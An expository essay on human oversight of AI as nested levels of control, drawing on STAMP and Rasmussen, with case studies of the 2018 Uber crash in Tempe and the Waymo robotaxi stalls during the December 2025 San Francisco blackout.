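# Human Oversight of AI Inside Organisations, Societies and Environments: A Systems-of-Systems View of Safety

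## Nested levels of control around a human and an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when it is about to cause harm. Most writing on the subject is about whether one person overseeing one system can notice its errors and do anything about them. Research on industrial accidents suggests a wider view that includes the organisation the person works for, its regulators and competitors, and the society and physical environment they all depend on. On the systems-of-systems view, analysts have to study safety at all of these levels, because some failures appear only when many parts interact, even though each part is sound on its own.

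### The radiologist and the people behind her

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through an invented hospital case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, in which a patient may have an acute bleed in the head. An AI tool analyses the CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the same images, accepts or rejects the tool's finding, and decides under time pressure what to do. She can miss a bleed, find it too late, or send a healthy patient for an unnecessary procedure.

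Other people oversee the radiologist and the tool. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions and report the problem to the vendor. A real deployment would also involve a health system that sets budgets and a regulator whose approval the vendor needs. With the radiologist and the tool, they form a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and technology jointly produce an outcome, in this case a diagnosis.

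A level is a scale at which an analyst can study the safety of this arrangement. The smallest is the human-AI pair. The levels above it are the fleet or group of systems (for instance, every copy of the tool in every hospital), the organisation, the state or market, society, and the physical environment.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. For oversight to be deliberate, someone must give a named person the role, the training and a place in the organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who holds the role but signs every report unread does not provide effective oversight.

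The same authors divide oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. The radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns over many cases. A developer notices that accuracy is falling and retrains the tool.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer reads patient reports and orders the retraining.

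One person may fill several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a finding and also reports a run of similar errors to the developers is both a user and an overseer. Local oversight is oversight of a single AI system or its individual outputs.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in a narrower sense. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records how the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained the difference at a 2025 seminar from which the three-layer framework grew. Under the Act, oversight takes place while the system is in use and requires someone who can intervene in its operation, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. The radiologist fits this description, but the governance committee mostly does not.

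*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for review after the fact or for policy and governance work. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some means of control, because an auditor who spots a danger but cannot get anyone to halt the system has not prevented the harm.

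### The feedback loop and the process model

In Gaube and colleagues' account, the overseer follows the same cycle in every layer. She gathers information, weighs the risk against the goals of oversight, decides, and acts or refrains from acting. Her action changes the situation, which produces new information. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and control theory names its parts. A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts to keep a process within safe limits. A control action is what the controller does to the process, and feedback is the information it receives about the result. The radiologist takes a control action when she overrides the tool. Her feedback consists of the images, the probability score and, some hours later, the patient's state.

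A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. Leveson takes these four conditions from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The process model is the controller's picture of what state the process is in. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while the model in air traffic control is very large. A person's process model is a mental model, which can be wrong or out of date.

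Someone who supervises automation needs two such models, one of the process and one of the automation. The radiologist has to form a view of both the patient's brain and the tool, such as which kinds of bleed it tends to miss. A 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia, shows what can happen when the second model is wrong. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 wanted to steer towards a radio beacon, Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R, so they typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nothing on the display showed the pilots that they had not picked the nearest beacon with that letter.

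Feedback can be false as well as missing. According to Leveson, a valve indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed only that power had reached the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved. Feedback can also arrive late, and a controller with old information may take an action that no longer suits the situation.

Leveson argues that software can be critical to safety even when it only advises a human, and this applies directly to advisory AI tools. Developers often claim that such software is not critical to safety because the human decides. But the software controls the process indirectly, through the person who relies on it, so its errors can lead to accidents.

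### How the loops stack

Hospital management controls the radiologist's work much as she controls the diagnosis. Its control actions are protocols, rosters and training, and its feedback is audits and incident reports. Management in turn is what the regulator tries to keep within limits. A control structure is a map of the controllers at all levels, with the control actions and feedback between them. Each level places constraints on the one below, and it needs information from below to know whether the constraints hold. For the head-scan case the map might look like this, though the outer rows go beyond what Gaube and colleagues describe:

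| Level | Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI pair | Radiologist | Accepts or overrides a finding | Images, score, patient's later course |
| Fleet or group of systems | Vendor's developers | Retrain the tool wherever it runs | Error rates from many hospitals |
| Organisation | Governance committee, clinical lead | Restrict or suspend the tool | Audits, incident reports |
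| State or market | Legislature, regulator, insurers | Laws, approvals, liability | Inspections, accident reports |
| Society | Voters, press, patient groups | Political and public pressure | News, personal experience |
| Physical environment | None | None; it is a source of disturbances such as power cuts | None |

This view of safety as nested levels of control owes most to the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. He and his colleagues began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study the operators, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then management, and finally law. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the resulting hierarchy. From bottom to top, its levels are the hazardous process and the work on it, staff, management, the company, regulators and associations, and government. Laws, regulations, company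 policy and plans pass down through the levels, while logs, operations reviews, incident reports and accident analyses pass up.

Rasmussen objected that academic disciplines had divided the levels of this structure among themselves. Engineers knew the process, psychologists the operator and lawyers the statute, but few people followed a single hazard through every level. He also thought the upward flow of information got too little attention: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The levels also changed at different speeds, with technology the fastest, management slower and legislation the slowest. Regulators in the United States typically took six to ten years to work out detailed rules.

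His example of what can go wrong is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment and weight. Truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger management allowed too many people aboard. Operations managers moved the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure, and the crew changed its docking routine. People in separate departments and companies made these decisions at different times, each to save money or effort locally. They could not see from their own positions how the decisions combined.

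Such a pattern can build up over years. Rasmussen describes a steady migration towards the edge of safe practice as management pushes for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working. In a plant with several layers of defence, one layer can weaken without any visible effect. This migration is usually called drift, the slow loss of safety margin through many small adjustments, each reasonable when it was made. Leveson finds drift at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where no single decision had made the plant dangerous. Before the gas disaster of 1984, the company had eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce.

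### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended Rasmussen's upper levels down into the technical system and up to its designers. Her 2004 model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains why accidents happen and therefore what investigators should look for.

The older account treats an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to another, and the remedy is a stronger part or a backup that breaks the chain. Leveson objects that investigators choose the links. Before the Cali crash, the pilots asked for the Rozo approach and then entered the letter R. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for what connects these two events, from a rushed captain to the lack of a world standard for navigation databases. Each one fully explains the sequence, so an investigator who settles on the captain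 will leave the database unchanged.

In STAMP, a loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a patient's death from an untreated bleed. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under bad conditions, such as a signed report of "no bleed" for a patient who has one. Safety means enforcing constraints that keep the system out of hazardous states, and an accident means that the control structure did not enforce them. The immediate cause is often an unsafe control action, which creates a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too late or too soon. The companion method, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), is used to find hazards in advance by examining a control structure instead of listing broken parts.

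STAMP treats component failure as one cause of accidents among several. A component fails when it no longer does what its specification requires. An emergent failure is a harm that arises from the interaction of parts, each of which may be working as designed. Leveson calls this a "system accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A cascade in which ten components fail is still component failure, because the distinction doesn't depend on how many parts break.

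Her clearest example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. Catalyst had just gone in and the cooling water was only beginning to increase, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, and its contents blew out through the relief valve into the air.

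More reliable parts would not have helped, because every part did its job. Leveson places the error in the design of the whole, so she would agree that the specification was bad. But an inspector who checked each part against its own specification would have found no fault, because the missing constraint concerned the relation between two parts: the water valve must open before the catalyst valve. She makes the same point with a single valve in a plant. An engineer can work out the valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on what surrounds it. Similarly, an accurate scan-reading tool may still be unsafe to use, depending on the hospital around it.

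Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses a 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, which happened even though the protective equipment worked as designed. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming it with a solvent, ethylbenzene. The solvent reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

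The explosion had causes at several levels of the control structure. Designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents at other Shell sites had not corrected the belief at Moerdijk. The operators had written their own start-up instructions without the experience to do so. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Leveson chose this accident to illustrate her own method, STAMP, so the case shows what the method can reveal but not how common such accidents are. The interaction was also not the plant's only problem, because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

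The hospital could produce an emergent failure of its own. Suppose the vendor raises the tool's alarm threshold, within its specification, to reduce false alarms. The hospital sees fewer alarms and allots less time to each scan, as its protocol allows. After months without a serious miss, the radiologists look only briefly at scans the tool has not flagged. Both the tool and the radiologists now miss small bleeds, yet separate audits of the vendor, the hospital and the radiologists would each find nothing wrong.

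### When nobody is in charge of the whole

The ladder from staff to government has someone above every controller. Many arrangements have no such person. A system of systems is a whole made of systems that are run and managed independently and have effects together that none has alone. The usual description comes from the engineer Mark Maier, whose five traits Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, adopt. The Internet, one of Maier's own examples, has all five:

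- **Operational independence.** A company's network still serves the company's own staff after someone unplugs it from the rest.
- **Managerial independence.** Thousands of owners buy and run their networks for their own purposes. No central body can force a standard on them, though large providers can refuse to carry traffic.
- **Evolutionary development.** Networks join and leave at will, and engineers replace protocols while the whole keeps running.
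- **Emergent behaviour.** The World Wide Web grew on top of the Internet, and people put it to uses far from the exchange of scientific data for which its makers had planned it. Network-wide collapse under heavy traffic is emergent too, and engineers have to choose their settings carefully to avoid it.
- **Geographical distribution.** The parts lie all over the world.

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, argues that only the first two traits determine whether something is a system of systems. A guided missile is extremely complicated, but it is an ordinary system because its motor and sensor have no use apart from the missile and no managers with purposes of their own. A set of radars, missile batteries and command posts is also an ordinary system if one authority buys and commands all of it and removes whatever would let the parts operate alone, even if it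 covers hundreds of square miles. A set that fits on one warship is still a system of systems if its parts keep separate commands and can fight on their own.

By this test the scan-reading tool is only a complicated system. The hospital, the vendor and the health system together are a system of systems, because the hospital could read scans without the tool and the vendor has other customers. Maier warns that designers of systems of systems tend to believe they have more control than they do. Their influence is mostly limited to the interfaces, meaning the standards by which the parts exchange information, and to the incentives to cooperate. A safety analyst faces the same limit. If two vendors' tools feed the same patient record and their outputs interact badly, there may be no controller with both the feedback to notice the problem and the authority to act on it.

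### From the single pair to the planet

Flemisch and colleagues combine these pieces into one nested picture. A local human-AI system at a critical moment is at the centre, surrounded by systems of systems, then organisations, then societies, and finally the global environment, with a further box for space. The picture is shaped like a bow tie, after a diagram that safety engineers in the chemical industry use. The conditions that lead up to the critical moment fan out on the left, and the consequences fan out on the right. Compared with Rasmussen's ladder, the picture adds the sideways connections between independent systems and a physical world larger than the hazardous process at the bottom of the ladder. Analysts have to judge how far outwards a given analysis should go.

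The paper's broader subject is meaningful human control, roughly the idea that control should be effective and also make sense to the people it affects. Its most useful distinction for this section is between direct and indirect control, which differ in when people make the decisions. In direct control, someone closes the feedback loop in real time, as a driver does at the wheel. Direct control can reach across several levels at once. During the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, for example, a president in the White House Situation Room could have called off the mission as it unfolded. Indirect control works through decisions people made earlier, and the paper's example is rules of engagement. Societies and organisations draft these rules, instructors teach them to soldiers or engineers build them into machines, someone applies them in a situation the drafters never saw, and a court may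 judge the result afterwards.

In the hospital, the radiologist who overrides a finding has direct control. The vendor who chose the alarm threshold, the committee that wrote the protocol and the legislators who passed the AI Act have only indirect control over that scan, and all finished their part before the patient arrived. Most control at the higher levels is indirect. Flemisch and colleagues concede that indirect control weakens as its effects become less predictable, which happens with more time and greater system complexity, until most people would no longer call it control.

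Their model has not been tested as an engineer would test a control system, and they describe the diagram as a rough mind map. An analyst can use it as a reminder of which levels to examine, but not to measure how much each one contributed.

The systems-of-systems view therefore depends on the empirical claim that some serious harms involving AI are emergent failures between levels. Local oversight will miss these failures even if the overseer is competent, attentive and free to intervene, and finding them beforehand requires analysing the higher levels too. A case supports this claim if the people closest to the AI system did more or less what their role required and the harm arose from how the parts fitted together, and counts against it if one better alarm or one more attentive person would have prevented the harm.

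## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing driverless cars, had fitted with its own sensors and software. An Uber employee, the operator, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software went wrong. Her job was a very pure form of local oversight. The technology is now outdated, and companies such as Waymo have since begun running taxis with no operator in the car and remote staff on call.

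### The last six seconds

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, obtained the car's sensor data and a video of the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing of events to fractions of a second. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead.

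| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects an unknown object, "other"; predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
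| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
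| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a presumed goal, such as following a traffic lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Neither prediction allowed for someone walking across the road. Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would not have been enough by itself, because Uber's programmers had not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. The software could predict such a crossing only if it tracked a person continuously as a pedestrian.

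Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then withheld braking while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second, and the operator got no signal that the delay had begun. When the second was up, the car would have braked if braking within the limit could still have prevented the crash. It couldn't, so the software only sounded the alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

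The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

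### Why people stop watching

The investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, in simulated industrial plants and on the bridge of a passenger ship that ran aground. People get worse at catching failures as failures get rarer, so improving the software can make its human monitor less reliable. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the human-factors website Visual Expert, even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle make people less vigilant and slower to respond.

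*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a press report that Uber's cars had needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. This fits poorly with an explanation that depends on the system seldom failing. On this drive, however, the software had run without a break for the 19 minutes before the crash. Before that, it had sounded an alert and handed back control, and the operator had taken the wheel three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but Uber had designed the car not to sound one in the emergency until it was too late to help.

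The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system warned drivers of an imminent collision and braked if they did not respond, so it could have supplied both the missing feedback and the missing control action. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, got similar results on a test track with a moving dummy. Automatic braking would probably have mattered more than the warning for this operator,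 who had earlier needed three seconds to react.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it now kept the factory system on. Its engineers had changed the radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority.

### What Uber did not check

When the operator started her training in 2017, every test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber merged the two jobs that autumn. A new tablet had made recording easier, and one-person crews let the company run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg, and whose presence would have made her less likely to stream a television show.

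Uber still had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the fatal crash had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, so management's process model of her was of a good employee. Her recordings could have corrected that model, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed them. The threat of dismissal for using a phone was also a weak deterrent because operators were so unlikely to be caught.

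The company also lacked a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding risks, adding safeguards and checking that they still work. The division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department. The head of operations also served as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

This gap mattered because several decisions depended on one another. The engineers held back emergency braking, assuming that an attentive operator would step in. They also turned off Volvo's braking to avoid a technical conflict, and the company cut the crew to one because the tablet had simplified the work. Each decision had a reason, but together they left a single, barely supervised person as the main safeguard in an emergency. A safety manager reviewing the change to one operator should have asked what else relied on that operator's attention.

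Information did not reach the programmers from below either. Operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's trainers rehearsed these situations with motorised dummies. Yet the software had no provision for a pedestrian who meant to cross there. Uber added one after the crash. In a simulation of that night, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

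### What the regulators did not ask

Arizona had very few ways to control how Uber tested its cars. The governor's 2015 order on self-driving vehicles required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, asked only developers testing cars with nobody inside for a written statement that they met some basic conditions. Uber had an operator in every car, so it did not have to submit one. The state relied on the operators' presence without asking how Uber kept them attentive.

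Arizona had chosen this approach deliberately. In December 2016 the governor welcomed Uber from California "with open arms and wide open roads", according to a University of York course on FutureLearn. By then Uber had been testing in Arizona for months without the public's knowledge.

Federal supervision did not fill the gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers, and a test car driven by software under human supervision does not fit neatly into either category. The agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but it did not require them or publish evaluations of those it received. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers held permits to test in California alone.

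Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance shows what a state could have asked for. For tests above 25 mph, it called for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. It is hard to say whether such a rule would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study on whether such state rules improve safety. Uber could also have described its phone ban, three-week training course and cameras in an application without revealing how rarely anyone checked the video.

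The physical environment also contributed. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the place where Herzberg crossed, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, about 115 metres away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

A map of levels shows which controllers to examine. Macrae, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, adds a list of the kinds of weakness to look for at each level. He analysed 48 public documents on the crash, including NTSB files, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations, and grouped what he found into five sources of risk:

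- Structural risk comes from the way parts depend on one another. Repeated misclassification prevented the software from predicting Herzberg's path, so it recognised the emergency late, and the one-second delay then used up most of the time that was left.
- Organisational risk comes from how people arrange and supervise the work. Examples are the lone operators, the unwatched video and the missing safety management system.
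- Technological risk comes from the limits of the equipment. Uber relied entirely on experimental software to avoid collisions while a simpler braking system in the same car was off.
- Epistemic risk comes from gaps in what people know. Uber's staff reportedly took days to review serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. A few days before the crash, a manager who thought the fleet had outgrown the company's capacity to learn from such events advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".
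- Cultural risk comes from shared values and beliefs. Managers reportedly prized the number of miles driven autonomously, and Uber's former chief executive had called driverless cars a matter of survival for the company. Operators and engineers had no authority to halt testing over a safety concern.

The framework is most useful for tracing how these weaknesses reinforced one another. Macrae links the move to one operator with the focus on mileage, and the suppression of sudden braking with a reported target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. These motives come from press reports based largely on company insiders. Uber told investigators that it made the changes because it wanted more cars on the road and fewer false alarms. Both accounts could be true, but there is much stronger evidence for what Uber did than for why it did it.

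Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single crash. His categories also overlap. For example, he counts the one-second delay as both a structural and a technological risk. An investigator can use the list to avoid missing a type of cause, but not to rank the causes by importance.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert finds this ranking "highly surprising", because the investigators accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation.

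The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that the state had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

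The anthropologist Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), before the charges came. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. Elish's first full example is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Headlines blamed human error, and the plant's operators had made matters worse by shutting off pumps. But their control room had no direct display of the water level, which they needed, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. MIT Technology Review, which quotes Elish on the Uber case, notes that safety drivers usually have little influence over the design of the technology they work with.

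One objection is that the Uber operator breached a clear duty. Watching the road was her main task, and her training had covered the ban on phones. Nobody can stay perfectly vigilant for hours, but she chose to stream a show and had set up the phone before the car left the garage. She could also have braked at any moment, so she had more control over the car than Elish's definition allows. An account that spreads responsibility across many levels should not excuse her.

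This reply is right about her conduct. One attentive person would probably have prevented the death, so Tempe was not a purely emergent failure. But better local oversight was not up to her alone. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones and could expect that others were doing the same. Its decisions affected how likely such a lapse was to go unnoticed and how much protection a pedestrian would have when one occurred. The case therefore supports a more modest claim than the full systems-of-systems view, namely that decisions at higher levels affect how often local oversight fails and how much harm results.

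After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death but did not change its testing rules. In November 2019, other developers could still test there with a single operator, on the same terms as Uber had.

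## Waymo's stalled robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the street. Unlike the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Waymo's taxis have no operator on board. They share a pool of remote workers, so how soon a car gets human help depends on how many other cars need it at the same time.

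### The rule for a dark traffic light

When a traffic light has no power, a Waymo car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then crosses in turn. Usually the car goes ahead without help, but sometimes it first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. It then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo (2026) explained this procedure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers.

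Remote workers answer specific questions from the cars' software, which can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, so as controllers they get feedback only when a car sends a request. They can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate inquiry report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

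About 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. The number on duty during the blackout two months earlier may have been different. That ratio can be adequate if cars rarely need help, but outsiders cannot check how often they do because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene.

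The rule is sensible for a single car, because stopping to ask takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash. But it assumes that a worker will be free to answer.

### 20 December, hour by hour

Waymo's filing gives the company's account of the day. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* gives the time the main outage began.

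| Time | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Cars start to meet dark traffic lights | |
| 1:09 pm | | Main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | A car blocks traffic near the burning substation | Firefighters arrive and have to move the car |
| 3:00 pm | Starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
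| 4:00 pm | Tells a newspaper that its cars are still serving the city | |
| 5:00 pm | Requests to remote workers start to rise far above normal | |
| 5:14 pm | A stopped car blocks an ambulance on its way to a call | Ambulance sets out; staff call the hotline at 5:28 |
| 5:32 pm | A car blocks Grant Avenue in Chinatown | Firefighters set out for a fire nearby; a dispatcher calls the hotline at 5:43 and is still on hold at 5:53 |
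| 5:46 pm | | Mayor texts the co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Suspends its ride service | Ambulance staff call again to ask when help will come |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Parks cars or sends them to depots | City receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Co-chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear | |

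Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops there that lasted two minutes or more, about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later mistook these stops for cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops. In at least 63 cases, someone had to collect it.

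The rule worked at most junctions. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the day of the outage. Dividing the number of stops by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The city did not attribute any death or injury to these delays. It also conceded that it could not fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway. But its staff probably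 undercounted the incidents, since they were busy with the emergency.

The city had as much trouble reaching a person at Waymo as the cars did. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the responder hotline and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 line received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and dispatchers could not answer the public while they waited for Waymo. Waymo later blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline as well. The blackout had increased requests for Waymo's help from both its cars and the emergency services at the same time, and the company could not keep up with either.

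Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. But a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, and *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) dates the first complaint to the city's helpline about a stalled Waymo to around 2:30 pm. Both accounts may be accurate, since a few cars could have stalled in the afternoon before requests overwhelmed the remote workers in the evening.

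### How a queue of cars builds up

A simple calculation shows how human reviewers can cope easily for months and then become overloaded within minutes. Assume, for simplicity, that 70 workers are all free to help 800 cars in San Francisco, and that each request takes 30 seconds. Each worker can handle 120 requests an hour, so together they can handle 8,400.

If each car sends one request an hour, the workers receive 800 requests an hour and are idle more than nine-tenths of the time. If each car sends one every five minutes, they receive 9,600 an hour and fall behind by 1,200 an hour, or 20 a minute. The backlog grows only because requests are more frequent, not because the cars or the workers perform worse.

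The backlog would not keep growing at that rate, however, because a car that is already waiting does not send new requests. Suppose instead that each car drives for five minutes after an answer and then has to ask again. The backlog then levels off once enough cars are standing still. Where it levels off depends heavily on how long each request takes:

| Time per request | Requests handled per hour | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average wait for a worker |
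|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 700 | 100 | 13 seconds |
| 1 minute | 4,200 | 350 | 450 | 5.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | 175 | 625 | 16 minutes |

Each answer keeps one car moving for five minutes, a twelfth of an hour, so the number of moving cars is a twelfth of the number of requests handled per hour. The other cars are stopped, either waiting for a worker or being helped by one. If a confusing scene makes workers take one minute per request instead of half a minute, the number of stopped cars more than quadruples.

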